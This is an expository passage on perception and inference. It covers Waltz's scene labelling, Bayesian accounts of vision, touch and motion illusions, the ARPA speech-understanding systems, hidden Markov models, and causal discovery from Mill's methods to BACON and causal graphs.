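Waltz, a doctoral student at MIT, extended the method to scenes with shadows. He added labels for shadow edges and for cracks between touching blocks. He also recorded whether the surface on each side of a line was lit, facing away from the light or in another object's shadow. Mackworth counts 53 labels and 3,256 possible corners in the final system.

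With so many possibilities, Waltz expected to need a long search. He first wrote a program that checked each junction's possible labellings and removed any that did not match at least one possibility at every neighbouring junction. After each removal, it checked the neighbours again. He was "amazed" that in the first few scenes this step alone left a single label for every line. In more complicated scenes it left only a few lines undecided, some of which he could not label himself. The program's running time was roughly proportional to the number of lines.

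The extra labels helped because most combinations of them are impossible. In a simpler scheme, three of the seven labels could appear on the outline of a scene, so about 18 per cent of the possible pairs could. With the more detailed labels, that share fell below 2 per cent. A shadow also gives information about the surface it falls on and the direction of the light, so a drawing with shadows can be easier to interpret than one without.

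Waltz wanted his program to eliminate impossible interpretations instead of picking the most probable one. But he had already used probability in choosing what to put in the lists. He left out some arrangements of blocks because they were extremely unlikely, and some junctions that would appear only if the eye, the light and an object lined up to within a few degrees. Leaving them out in effect gave them a prior of 0. He also provided optional rules for choosing among the remaining interpretations, such as preferring those with fewer objects or those that treat an ambiguous region as a shadow.

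### From drawings to photographs

Much of the problem of seeing is already solved in a line drawing. A photograph records only the brightness at each point, so a program has to infer where the lines are. Suppose two faces of a block have brightness 100 and 104, and random camera noise typically changes each reading by about 5. A program that reports an edge wherever neighbouring readings differ by 4 or more will miss the real edge in some places and find many false edges within each face. If it reports only differences of 20 or more, it will avoid most of the false edges but miss the real one. Even a clear change in brightness could come from a stain or a printed letter, neither of which had a label in Waltz's system.

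Mackworth judged in 1975 that line-following methods like Roberts's were usually too weak to produce the complete drawing that the next stage needed. Averaging many readings along an edge would reduce the noise, but only if the program had already located the edge. Guzmán proposed a program that would use a partial interpretation of the scene to predict where a line was missing, then examine that place closely. But finding the lines and interpreting the scene each require some progress on the other.

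Errors in the drawing could be serious for a method based on elimination. If a line was missing, the correct labelling might no longer be on a junction's list, and removing everything inconsistent with the remaining labels could spread the mistake. Waltz added junctions for the most common kinds of missing line, but his program generally failed when more than a few lines of other kinds were missing. He thought it was even worse that the program might find a consistent interpretation of a faulty drawing, because nothing would then indicate the error.

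Even perfect drawings can be hard to interpret. In *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes*, Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a drawing shows any possible arrangement of opaque, flat-faced solids, even without shadows or cracks and with no more than three planes meeting at a point. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially longer as the hardest cases grow. The proof concerns the worst cases, so it is consistent with Waltz's program being fast on the drawings he gave it. Kirousis and Papadimitriou also had positive results for scenes in which any two faces are parallel or at right angles.

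As in chess, a faster computer would help with this difficulty to some extent, but it would still find four interpretations of the block.

### Perception as unconscious inference

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the 1860s that perception depends on "unconscious inferences". He argued that we see whatever objects would normally have to be present to produce our sensations. Mackworth notes that Roberts's program, which formed a hypothesis about an object and then tested it against the picture, resembled this view. Later researchers expressed Helmholtz's idea using Bayes' rule, with possible scenes as the hypotheses and the image as the evidence.

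A round patch on a wall that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose the patch slopes by 30 degrees near its upper and lower edges, and the lamp is 45 degrees above or below the viewer's line of sight. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces. The upper part of a bump tilts upwards, so it faces within 15 degrees of a lamp above, and its relative brightness is cos 15° = 0.97. The lower part faces 75 degrees away from the lamp, so its relative brightness is cos 75° = 0.26. In a dent the slopes are reversed, so a lamp below gives the same two values.

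Now suppose that bumps and dents are equally common and that the light comes from above in 90 per cent of scenes:

| Scene | Upper part | Lower part | Number in 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, lit from above | 0.97 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Dent, lit from below | 0.97 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Bump, lit from below | 0.26 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Dent, lit from above | 0.26 | 0.97 | 45 |

A patch that is bright at the top rules out the last two rows. Of the 50 scenes left, 45 are bumps, so the probability of a bump is 90 per cent. If light came from below as often as from above, that probability would be 50 per cent. The image is equally likely under both remaining hypotheses, so the 90 per cent comes from the prior on lighting.

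People do usually see such a disc as a bump, and as a dent when the picture is upside down. In 1970 Wayne Hershberger found that chickens raised in cages lit from below still responded to shaded pictures as if the light came from above, which suggests that their assumption did not come from experience. In people, however, experience can change the assumption. In a 2004 study by Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst, people touched shaded shapes that felt as they would if the light came from a different direction. When they later judged shapes by sight alone, the direction they assumed for the light had shifted towards the trained direction.

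### Combining sight and touch

The disc calculation used invented figures for the prior. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published an experiment in which they could measure almost everything the theory needed. They asked four people to judge the height of a virtual ridge that they could see, or feel between finger and thumb, or both. People saw the ridge through three-dimensional glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against their fingers, so the experimenters could make the seen and felt heights differ and add noise to the visual display.

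If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height is more likely than another beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

combined height = w × height by sight + (1 − w) × height by touch

w = (1/σ²ₛ) / (1/σ²ₛ + 1/σ²ₜ)

Here σₛ and σₜ measure the spread of the errors from sight and touch, so the more reliable sense gets more weight. The combined estimate is also more reliable than either sense alone:

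σ² = σ²ₛσ²ₜ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₜ)

Ernst and Banks first tested each sense separately, to find the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect. For a 55 mm ridge, this was about 4.7 mm by touch, 2.2 mm by sight with a clear display, and 11 mm by sight with the noisiest display. The formula then gives sight about 82 per cent of the weight with the clear display and 15 per cent with the noisiest. In some trials, the ridge looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high. For these, the formula predicts that people would judge it to be about 56.9 mm high with the clear display and 52.9 mm with the noisiest.

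Their judgements came close to these predictions. They also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either one alone, and the improvement was about as large as the formula predicts. This is strong evidence for the formula, because the experimenters had set the weights from separate trials and could not adjust them to fit the results. It does not show that people calculate with probabilities, since a simpler process could produce the same weights. The ability seems to take years to develop. In 2008 Monica Gori and colleagues found that children younger than about eight did not combine sight and touch this way, and relied mostly on one sense even when the other was more accurate.

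### Why some moving shapes appear to change direction

Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson argued in 2002 that a single prior, an expectation of slow movement, could explain many illusions of motion. Suppose a person looks through a small round hole at a long vertical edge moving to the right at 2 cm a second. If the edge has no marks on it, the person cannot tell whether it is also sliding up or down, so the image fits any velocity with a rightward part of 2 cm a second. The edge's speed is 2 cm a second if it is not sliding, and about 2.8 if it is also sliding upwards at 2 cm a second. An expectation of slow movement would favour the first possibility.

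They applied this to a rhombus moving horizontally across a screen. Each side supplies information only about movement at right angles to itself. The sides of a fat rhombus point in quite different directions, so together they determine its velocity. The sides of a thin, slanted rhombus are nearly parallel, so they supply much less information about movement along its length. When the contrast with the background is high, the measurements are precise enough to determine the direction anyway. When the contrast is low, the measurements are noisy, and the prior favours a slower, diagonal movement. People do see a thin, faint rhombus moving diagonally and a thin, bright one moving horizontally. With only one adjustable number, the same model accounted for several other illusions, including the tendency of faint patterns to seem slower.

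However, Peter Thompson and colleagues reported in 2006 that faint patterns can seem faster than bright ones at high speeds. A prior for slow speeds does not predict this on its own, so either the model needs a further assumption or some of these illusions have another cause.

### Is perception optimal?

In many experiments, people do worse than they would if they followed Bayes' rule. If a faint target appears in 80 per cent of trials, an observer who is unsure should usually report seeing it. People do become more willing to report it, but typically by less than they should. In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many such findings and concluded that perceptual decisions are often not optimal. They recommended that researchers stop arguing about optimality and try to identify the observer's likelihoods, priors, cost function and decision rule, whether or not these are optimal.

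One reply is that an observer can use Bayes' rule without being optimal. Someone who believes that light comes from overhead 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent, will make avoidable mistakes even if every calculation is correct. Another reply is that optimality is too high a standard, because an ideal observer has unlimited time and memory. On Brain Inspired in 2026, Griffiths said that psychologists tend to hold people to unrealistic standards, whereas computer scientists know that no algorithm can do everything as fast as one might like. He thinks that logic and probability theory describe fairly well what an ideal agent should do, and that the open question is how real systems approximate that ideal.

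These replies are reasonable, but they also make the theory harder to refute. If you lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects are usually heavier, so a prior based on experience should make the larger one feel heavier. Some researchers therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams showed that a Bayesian model could produce the illusion if it assumed that people also have expectations about how the densities of two objects compare. Their explanation may be right, but it needs independent evidence for those expectations.

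Experimenters can get such evidence by controlling the prior. In 2025 Charles Findling and colleagues in the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, reported on mice trained to turn a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a while, then switched without warning to favouring the other side. Using this information improved the mice's choices when the pattern was hard to see. The researchers found signals related to the mice's expectations in at least a fifth of the brain regions they examined, including early visual areas, which suggests that the prior affects more than the final decision. But the mice's expectations fitted a running average of their own recent choices better than the estimate an ideal observer would have made from the same trials.

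## Why could rules not turn sound into words?

A listener has the same kind of problem as a viewer, because more than one string of words could have produced the sound that reaches the ear. Each speech sound can reach the ear in many forms, some of them almost identical to forms of other speech sounds. This makes it hard for a program to name the sounds in order. If it could, it would need little more than a dictionary to find the words, since English has only about 40 distinct speech sounds and a dictionary lists the sounds in each word.

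### One sound, many forms

Neighbouring sounds blend because the tongue and lips are already moving towards the next sound. The mouth and throat strengthen certain frequencies of the voice, called formants. In 1967 Alvin Liberman and colleagues described how the second formant rises from about 2,200 to 2,600 hertz at the start of "dee" and falls from about 1,200 to 700 hertz at the start of "doo". People hear the same "d" in both, although the two patterns have little in common.

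Speakers also differ. In 1952 Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney recorded 76 men, women and children saying ten words such as "heed", "hod" and "hawed". They measured the first two formants of each vowel and found that different vowels overlapped. The children's "hawed" averaged 680 and 1,060 hertz, which is closer to the men's "hod", at 730 and 1,090, than to the men's "hawed", at 570 and 840. A program given only the men's averages would mistake a typical child's "hawed" for "hod". A later study, *Acoustic characteristics of American English vowels*, repeated the work with 139 speakers and found a different amount of overlap. Its listeners still identified nearly all the vowels correctly, so they must have used more than these averages.

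Speech has no reliable gaps between words either. There is often a silence inside a word, as when the tongue blocks the air before the "t" in "what", and often none between words, as when "did you" becomes "didja". Early systems avoided the problem by making people pause after every word. The handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013) gives the dictation program Dragon Dictate as an example. Without pauses, the boundaries would be easy to find if the words were already known, but a program has to work them out, as an infant does.

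These uncertainties multiply the number of possible phrases. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", and so has four candidates for a three-word phrase: "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings". A longer utterance with ten such two-way uncertainties would have 1,024 candidates.

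### The ARPA project

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department began a five-year project on understanding speech. A study group chaired by Allen Newell set the goal of having a system by 1976 that accepted connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar for one narrow task. The system should misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. A sentence counted as understood if the system produced the right query or command, even if it got a word wrong.

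The group recommended using many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics to meaning. Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon University, gave each kind to a separate program. For example, one program proposed syllables, another proposed words and another checked phrases against the grammar. Each program had a condition and an action, much like a production rule. The programs communicated by writing hypotheses on a shared "blackboard", each with a credibility score, and a scheduler chose which program to run next. When someone asked a database of research papers "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the system's hypotheses also included openings such as "are you always" and "are Reddy and" before it identified the right sentence.

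The system relied heavily on the grammar. Erman and colleagues report that the programs that proposed words from the sound found only about three-quarters of the words people had said. On average, a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth, with about 20 wrong candidates for the same stretch of speech.

HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), built by the company Bolt Beranek and Newman for a travel-planning task, also combined several kinds of knowledge, but a central program decided when to call on each. Its builders measured how reliable the different scores were and combined the scores using Bayes' rule. One of its search methods guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found would have the highest score of any it could find.

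Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, did most of its computation before it received any speech. A program spent 13 hours combining the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and rules for how words blend at their boundaries into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Every path through the network was a permitted way of saying a permitted sentence. Harpy recognised an utterance using a method called beam search, in which it moved through the sound from start to finish, compared it with many paths at once and dropped any path whose score fell too far below the best.

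Erman and colleagues give these results for the final tests, which include a fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The third column shows how many words the grammar allowed next, on average:

| System | Test sentences | Possible next words | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184, from five speakers | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22, from one speaker | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% |
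| HWIM | 124, from three speakers | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54, from one speaker | 105 | 76% |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target. We can compare it directly with Hearsay-II on the simpler grammar, where both did the same task, although 22 sentences is a very small test. HWIM had a much harder task. If 33 words can come next at every point, there are about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences, and if 196 can, there are about 11 quadrillion. Even this comparison is rough, because 33 and 196 are averages, and a grammar can have a high average if it allows a great many words in a few places and hardly any elsewhere.

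### Why Harpy did best

Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, suggested three reasons. The first was that Harpy's compiled network made it fast, so it could keep paths that contained several badly matching sounds. Hearsay-II had to discard hypotheses sooner and was more likely to throw away the right one. The second was that Harpy had better rules for how words blend together, which Hearsay-II could have used too. The third was that Harpy's builders had tested and adjusted it much more, because it took little computing time to run.

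The width of Harpy's beam also varied with the difficulty of the speech. When one path scored much better than the rest, few others were close enough to keep, and the search went quickly. When the sound was unclear, many paths had similar scores, and Harpy kept them all until later sounds separated them. It typically compared only about 3 per cent of the network's nodes with the sound.

The project was an imperfect test of expert rules against statistics. Harpy, whose network used rules written by people, did much better than HWIM, which used Bayes' rule. But Harpy also borrowed from a statistical system. According to Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy came from a comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, Hearsay-I (the predecessor of Hearsay-II) and Dragon. Dragon, written by a graduate student, James Baker, used probabilities throughout.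 Harpy kept Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one node to the next.

Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon got 51 per cent of test sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69 per cent, though Dragon was five to ten times slower. He thought Dragon's most valuable ideas were its combined network and its practice of delaying decisions. Harpy's success is good evidence for both. The case for probabilities came mostly from later work by Baker and a group at IBM.

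### Choosing the most probable words

Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, treated the words as a hidden cause of the sound and used Bayes' rule to work back to them. The IBM group, led by Frederick Jelinek, used the same approach. Jelinek had trained in information theory, which studies how to recover a message from a noisy channel, and he thought of the speaker's words as the message and the sound as what came out of the channel. If W is a string of words and A is the acoustic signal, the recogniser should choose the W that makes this product as large as possible:

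P(W) × P(A | W)

The prior, P(W), is the probability that someone says the words W, and the likelihood, P(A | W), is the probability of the sound A if they do.

A well-known example is "recognise speech", which can sound very like "wreck a nice beach". In quick speech the "g" of "recognise" may almost disappear, and a "p" after an "s" sounds much like a "b". Suppose the sound on some occasion fits "wreck a nice beach" three times as well, but people say "recognise speech" a hundred times as often:

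| Words | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 20 in a billion |
| wreck a nice beach | 1 in 100 million | 0.06 | 0.6 in a billion |

If these are the only candidates, the probability of "recognise speech" is 20/20.6, or 97 per cent, even though it fits the sound less well. If the speaker has been complaining about a new hotel on the coast, the two phrases might be equally likely before the sound is heard. The same sound would then give "wreck a nice beach" a probability of 75 per cent. A rule that chose words from the sound alone would have to give the same answer in both cases.

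### Where the prior came from

IBM's first experiments used an artificial grammar, so the group knew P(W), the probability of a word sequence, exactly. Around 1978 it moved on to sentences from office correspondence and had to estimate P(W) for real English. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that a linguist in the group said he would "just make a little grammar" but never did.

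The group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two before it, by counting how often each sequence of three words, or trigram, occurred in a large collection of text. But many good trigrams never occurred in the text. Counting alone would give these a prior probability of 0, so the recogniser would get the word wrong however clearly someone said it.

The solution was to mix the trigram estimate with cruder ones. Suppose "nice beach" is never followed by "towel" in the text, but "towel" follows "beach" 2 per cent of the time and is one in every 100,000 words overall. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated probability of "towel" after "nice beach" is:

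0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.006

A trigram model does not represent grammatical categories such as nouns, and Jelinek's group was sure that a proper grammatical model would do better. But when they added the parts of speech of the preceding words, the predictions did not improve.

### Hidden Markov models

The recogniser also has to calculate the likelihood, without being given the points where one sound ends and the next begins. Baker and the IBM group both used a hidden Markov model to do this. The model has a set of states that the observer cannot see. At each step it moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Each state also has a set of probabilities for the outputs it can produce, which the observer can see.

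A very small model might have two hidden states, the consonant "s" and the vowel "ee". Every hundredth of a second, a crude detector labels the sound as a hiss or a hum. It labels an "s" as a hiss 70 per cent of the time and a hum otherwise, and an "ee" as a hum 90 per cent of the time and a hiss otherwise. Speech sounds last for several hundredths of a second, so the state has an 80 per cent chance of staying the same from one label to the next. The two states are equally likely at the start.

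The detector reports hiss, hum, hum. There are eight possible sequences of states, and we want the most probable. The Viterbi algorithm finds it by keeping only the best path to each state at each step:

| Slice | Label | Best path ending in "s" | Best path ending in "ee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hiss | s: 0.35 | ee: 0.05 |
| 2 | hum | s, s: 0.084 | s, ee: 0.063 |
| 3 | hum | s, s, s: 0.020 | s, ee, ee: 0.045 |

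In the first slice, the figure for "s" is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A path can reach "ee" in the second slice from "s", which gives 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, or from "ee", which gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The algorithm keeps the path from "s" and multiplies its 0.07 by 0.9, the chance of a hum during "ee", to get 0.063. It can safely discard the other path because what happens next depends only on the present state, so that path can never become more probable than the one it kept.

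After two slices, the best guess is that the speaker is still saying "s" and the "hum" label was a mistake. The third label changes the most probable path to "s, ee, ee", which spells "see". If the third label had been a hiss, the most probable path would have been "s, s, s". A program that had to name each sound as it arrived could not use the third slice to interpret the second.

One second of speech has 100 slices, so even this model has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁰. The Viterbi algorithm compares only four moves per slice, or about 400 altogether. Noise in the signal doesn't change how long the algorithm takes.

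Baker combined models like this into models of whole sentences. He illustrated the method with a network for a language that contains only "What did you see?" and "Where did you go?". Each word in the network expands into its sounds, and each sound into its acoustic parts. The words "did you" appear twice, once after "what" and once after "where". If the two sentences shared a single copy, the network would also accept "What did you go?", because its state after "did you" would be the same whichever word came first. A designer can therefore add states to a hidden Markov model to record something about the past, though this makes the network bigger.

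The probabilities can also come from recordings. A training procedure starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which state produced each slice, then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats. Nobody has to write a rule for how an "s" before "ee" differs from an "s" before "oo" if the recordings contain enough of both.

### How the field changed sides

Many experts doubted that this could work. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recall that linguists knew that no natural language fitted a model with a finite number of states, and that researchers in artificial intelligence doubted such a simple model could represent grammar or meaning. The linguists were right about language, but a recogniser only needs a model accurate enough to rank the candidates correctly.

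In the 1980s, results began to favour the statistical approach. By 1984 IBM's Tangora system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words in roughly the time it took to say them, but it had to be trained on each speaker, and speakers had to pause between words. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models, recognised connected speech from speakers it had not been trained on. Bolt Beranek and Newman, which had built HWIM, started using hidden Markov models too, as did the Stanford Research Institute, another participant in the ARPA project. The institute's DECIPHER system features in SRI International's *75 Years of Innovation*.

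*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines still often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. Around 2010, neural networks began to replace the part of the hidden Markov model that linked states to sounds, and errors fell sharply. From 2014, researchers built networks that went from sound to text without the separate stages, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. In 2016 a group at Microsoft reported that its system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The newer networks use far more data to learn how probable words are given the sounds, but they still have to choose when the sound fits more than one candidate.

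### What listeners add to the sound

People also use what they know about words to decide what they have heard. In 1970 Richard Warren cut the first "s" out of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence and put a cough in its place. Nineteen of his twenty listeners said that no speech sound was missing, and the other one named the wrong sound. None of them could say exactly where the cough had been. When Warren left silence there instead, listeners noticed the gap. This makes sense if hearing is an inference, since a cough could have covered an "s", whereas silence is evidence that the speaker did not make the sound.

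In 1980 William Ganong tested the effect of known words more precisely. He made a series of sounds running from a clear "d" to a clear "t" and put each one before "-ash" and "-ask". His listeners knew "dash" and "task" as words, but not "tash" or "dask". They reported "d" more often before "-ash" than before "-ask", and the difference was largest for the ambiguous sounds in the middle of the series.

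Bayes' rule predicts that a listener's knowledge of words will decide what they hear when a sound is ambiguous but have little effect when it is clear. Suppose that knowledge favours "dash" over "tash" by 9 to 1. If the sound fits "d" and "t" equally well, the probability of "d" is 90 per cent. Now suppose the sound is a clear "t", which people produce 99 times as often when saying "t" as when saying "d". The odds are then 99 to 9 in favour of "t", a probability of about 92 per cent.

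In 2008, Dennis Norris and James McQueen built Shortlist B, a model of word recognition based on this principle. Its priors came from how common each word is. Its likelihoods came from an experiment in which Dutch listeners tried to identify short fragments of speech, so the model started with the confusions people make. The model explained why people recognise common words more easily, and why this advantage should matter most when the sound is unclear.

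In 2009 Naomi Feldman, Tom Griffiths and James Morgan applied Bayes' rule to the perception of single vowels. People find it harder to tell two sounds apart when both are close to a typical example of a vowel than when both lie near the boundary between vowels. In the model, the listener tries to recover the sound the speaker intended, knowing that noise has altered it. The best estimate is a weighted average of the sound that arrived and the vowel's typical value, much like the average of sight and touch in Ernst and Banks's experiment. If the typical value is 500 hertz and the weights are equal, a sound at 600 seems like 550 and one at 620 seems like 560, so a difference of 20 hertz shrinks to 10. Near a boundary, the sounds shift toward different vowels, which makes them easier to distinguish. The model also predicts that listeners will rely more on the typical value when there is more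 noise, and noise did strengthen the effect in the researchers' experiment.

### Do words change what we hear?

TRACE, a model published by James McClelland and Jeffrey Elman in 1986, explains the same effects without calculating probabilities. It is a network with units for acoustic features, speech sounds and words. In a process called interactive activation, units that support each other pass activation in both directions, and competing units suppress each other. When an ambiguous sound comes before "-ash", the unit for "dash" becomes active and sends activation back down to the unit for "d".

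Shortlist B has no feedback from words to sounds. The listener combines knowledge of words with the sound to decide what they heard, but this doesn't change the earlier analysis of the sound. Norris and McQueen argued that feedback could not improve recognition and might make it worse by counting the same evidence twice. In the example above, knowledge of words made the odds 9 to 1 in favour of "d". If the network treated the strengthened "d" as new evidence for "dash" and applied the 9 to 1 again, the odds would rise to 81 to 1, even though the listener had heard nothing more.

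Experimenters have tested for feedback by looking for its effect on the next sound. Listeners allow for the way neighbouring sounds blend, so they tend to hear a sound midway between "t" and "k" as "k" after an "s" and as "t" after a "sh". In 1988 Elman and McClelland ended "Christmas" and "foolish" with the same sound, midway between "s" and "sh". Listeners heard more "k"s after "Christmas" and more "t"s after "foolish", as if the word had made them hear a real "s" or "sh". Mark Pitt and McQueen replied in 1998 that "s" is more common after the last vowel of "Christmas", and "sh" after that of "foolish". When they balanced these frequencies, the effect on the next sound disappeared. But in 2021 Sahil Luthra and colleagues found a reliable effect using words they had tested more carefully beforehand, which favours feedback.

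Evidence of feedback would count against Shortlist B's account of the steps in hearing, but not necessarily against Bayes' rule. McClelland has since shown that a network with connections in both directions can reach the correct posterior probabilities if it is designed not to treat its own feedback as new evidence.

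## Why can causes not be deduced from observations?

A listener knows that someone's words caused the sound and has to work out which words, but a person looking for a cause often does not know whether two events are connected at all. David Hume pointed out that when one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball arrive and the second roll away, but we do not see the first *make* the second move. We observe only that events of one kind follow events of another. This does not establish that one causes the other, since storms regularly follow a falling barometer, but holding the needle up would not prevent a storm.

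### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out several methods for finding causes. The method of agreement looks for the one thing that all cases of an effect have in common. The method of difference compares a case with the effect and a case without it, and looks for the one thing that differs. Suppose a child sometimes gets a rash, and her parents suspect a new soap, a wool jumper or strawberries:

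| Day | Soap | Wool | Strawberries | Rash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tuesday | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Wednesday | no | yes | yes | no |

The two days with a rash have only the soap in common. The parents can prove that the soap is a cause if they know that every cause is on their list and always produces a rash on its own. They can then rule out wool and strawberries, because either would have produced a rash on Wednesday, and only the soap is left to explain Monday's rash.

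In practice, the list of suspects may be incomplete. If the clothes she wore on Monday and Tuesday had been washed with a different powder, the powder would fit the table as well as the soap does. The parents can add it to the list, but no number of further days will prove the list complete. The soap may also be harmful only in combination with something else. Three suspects form seven possible combinations, counting each one alone, but twenty form more than a million.

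Causes are hardest to deduce when they don't always produce their effects. If wool and strawberries each cause a rash only half the time, the child has a one in four chance of clear skin on Wednesday even though both are causes. Wool could then have caused Monday's rash and strawberries Tuesday's. Mill thought the characteristic weakness of the method of agreement was that different causes can produce the same effect.

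### A program that found laws

The strongest attempt to make discovery a matter of heuristic search was BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. They named it after Francis Bacon, who had wanted science to work up from observations by method. Its main rules looked for patterns in columns of numbers:

- If a quantity stays constant, propose that as a law.
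- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, consider their product.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the length of its year, P, with the Earth's values set to 1:

| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| P | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
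| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is constant. Versions of BACON also found Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric currents. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers represented, and four also found the planetary law.

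The program needed clean data, however. Even here D³/P² varies by about 0.3 per cent, and a programmer has to decide how much variation counts as constant. If the limit is too strict, the program will miss real laws because of measurement errors, and if it is too loose, it will report false ones. BACON also needed someone to choose the columns. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the program received only the relevant quantities, whereas Kepler had to work out which ones mattered. Kepler had earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting regular solids between their orbits.

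A law like Kepler's also does not identify a cause. The table does not show why a more distant planet takes longer to go round, which Newton later explained by gravity. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes how Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to explain why comets had followed similar paths in 1531, 1607 and 1682. The theory allowed for three comets that each passed once, or one comet on a long elliptical orbit. Halley judged it "highly probable, not to say demonstrative" that there was only one, and it came back in 1758 as he had predicted. The theory gave him the hypotheses, but he still had to weigh how likely three separate comets would be to follow such similar paths.

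### Causal graphs

In the 1980s and 1990s, Judea Pearl and a group that included Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed causal graphs, a precise way to describe such hypotheses. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Its central rule, the causal Markov condition, is that once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn more about it only from its effects.

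A sealed box might have three lamps on top, each on half the time. The middle lamp matches each of its neighbours 80 per cent of the time, and the outer lamps match each other 68 per cent of the time. But when the middle lamp is on, the left lamp is on 80 per cent of the time whether or not the right one is. Three different circuits could produce this pattern. The left lamp could control the middle one, which controls the right one, or the chain could run the other way. The middle lamp could also control both of the others. Each of the eight on-off combinations has the same probability under all three circuits. For example, the chance that all three lamps are on is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 in each case. An observer therefore can't learn which circuit the box contains by watching the lamps, no matter how long they watch.

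Switching the middle lamp on and off by hand would show the answer quickly, because the hand replaces whatever normally controls that lamp while leaving its effects in place:

| Hidden circuit | Left lamp | Right lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Left → middle → right | no change | changes |
| Right → middle → left | changes | no change |
| Left ← middle → right | changes | changes |

Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. If the left and right lamps both control the middle one, their states are unrelated until you take the middle lamp into account. This pattern differs from the one above, so an observer can deduce which way the arrows point, provided there is no hidden cause.

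The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast, even without any that contain loops:

| Variables | Possible graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The 25 graphs for three variables fall into only 11 groups, and all the graphs in a group imply the same pattern of dependence. A computer that checked every graph therefore still could not distinguish the three circuits in the box. For ten variables, checking every graph would also take about 130,000 years at a million graphs a second.

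Some programs do use deduction to learn causal graphs. They first run statistical tests to decide which variables depend on which, then deduce every graph that fits the results. This works well with plenty of data, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that it discards information, because each test turns a degree of evidence into a yes or a no. Two experiments that both narrowly miss the cut-off count as two findings of no link, even if together they are good evidence for a link. These programs also cannot treat one graph that fits the results as more probable than another.

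### How strong, and whether at all

Most experiments on how adults judge causes have used a single possible cause and a single effect. The simplest measure, contingency, is how much more often the effect occurs with the cause than without it:

contingency = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng argued that this measures only how events go together. She proposed causal power, the probability that the cause would produce the effect if nothing else did:

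causal power = contingency / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

The division matters because a cause cannot make a difference when the effect would have happened anyway. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) illustrates this with two chemicals that might switch on a gene in mice. The last row of the table uses a third measure, explained below.

| | First chemical | Second chemical |
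|---|---|---|
| Gene on, without injection | 30 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
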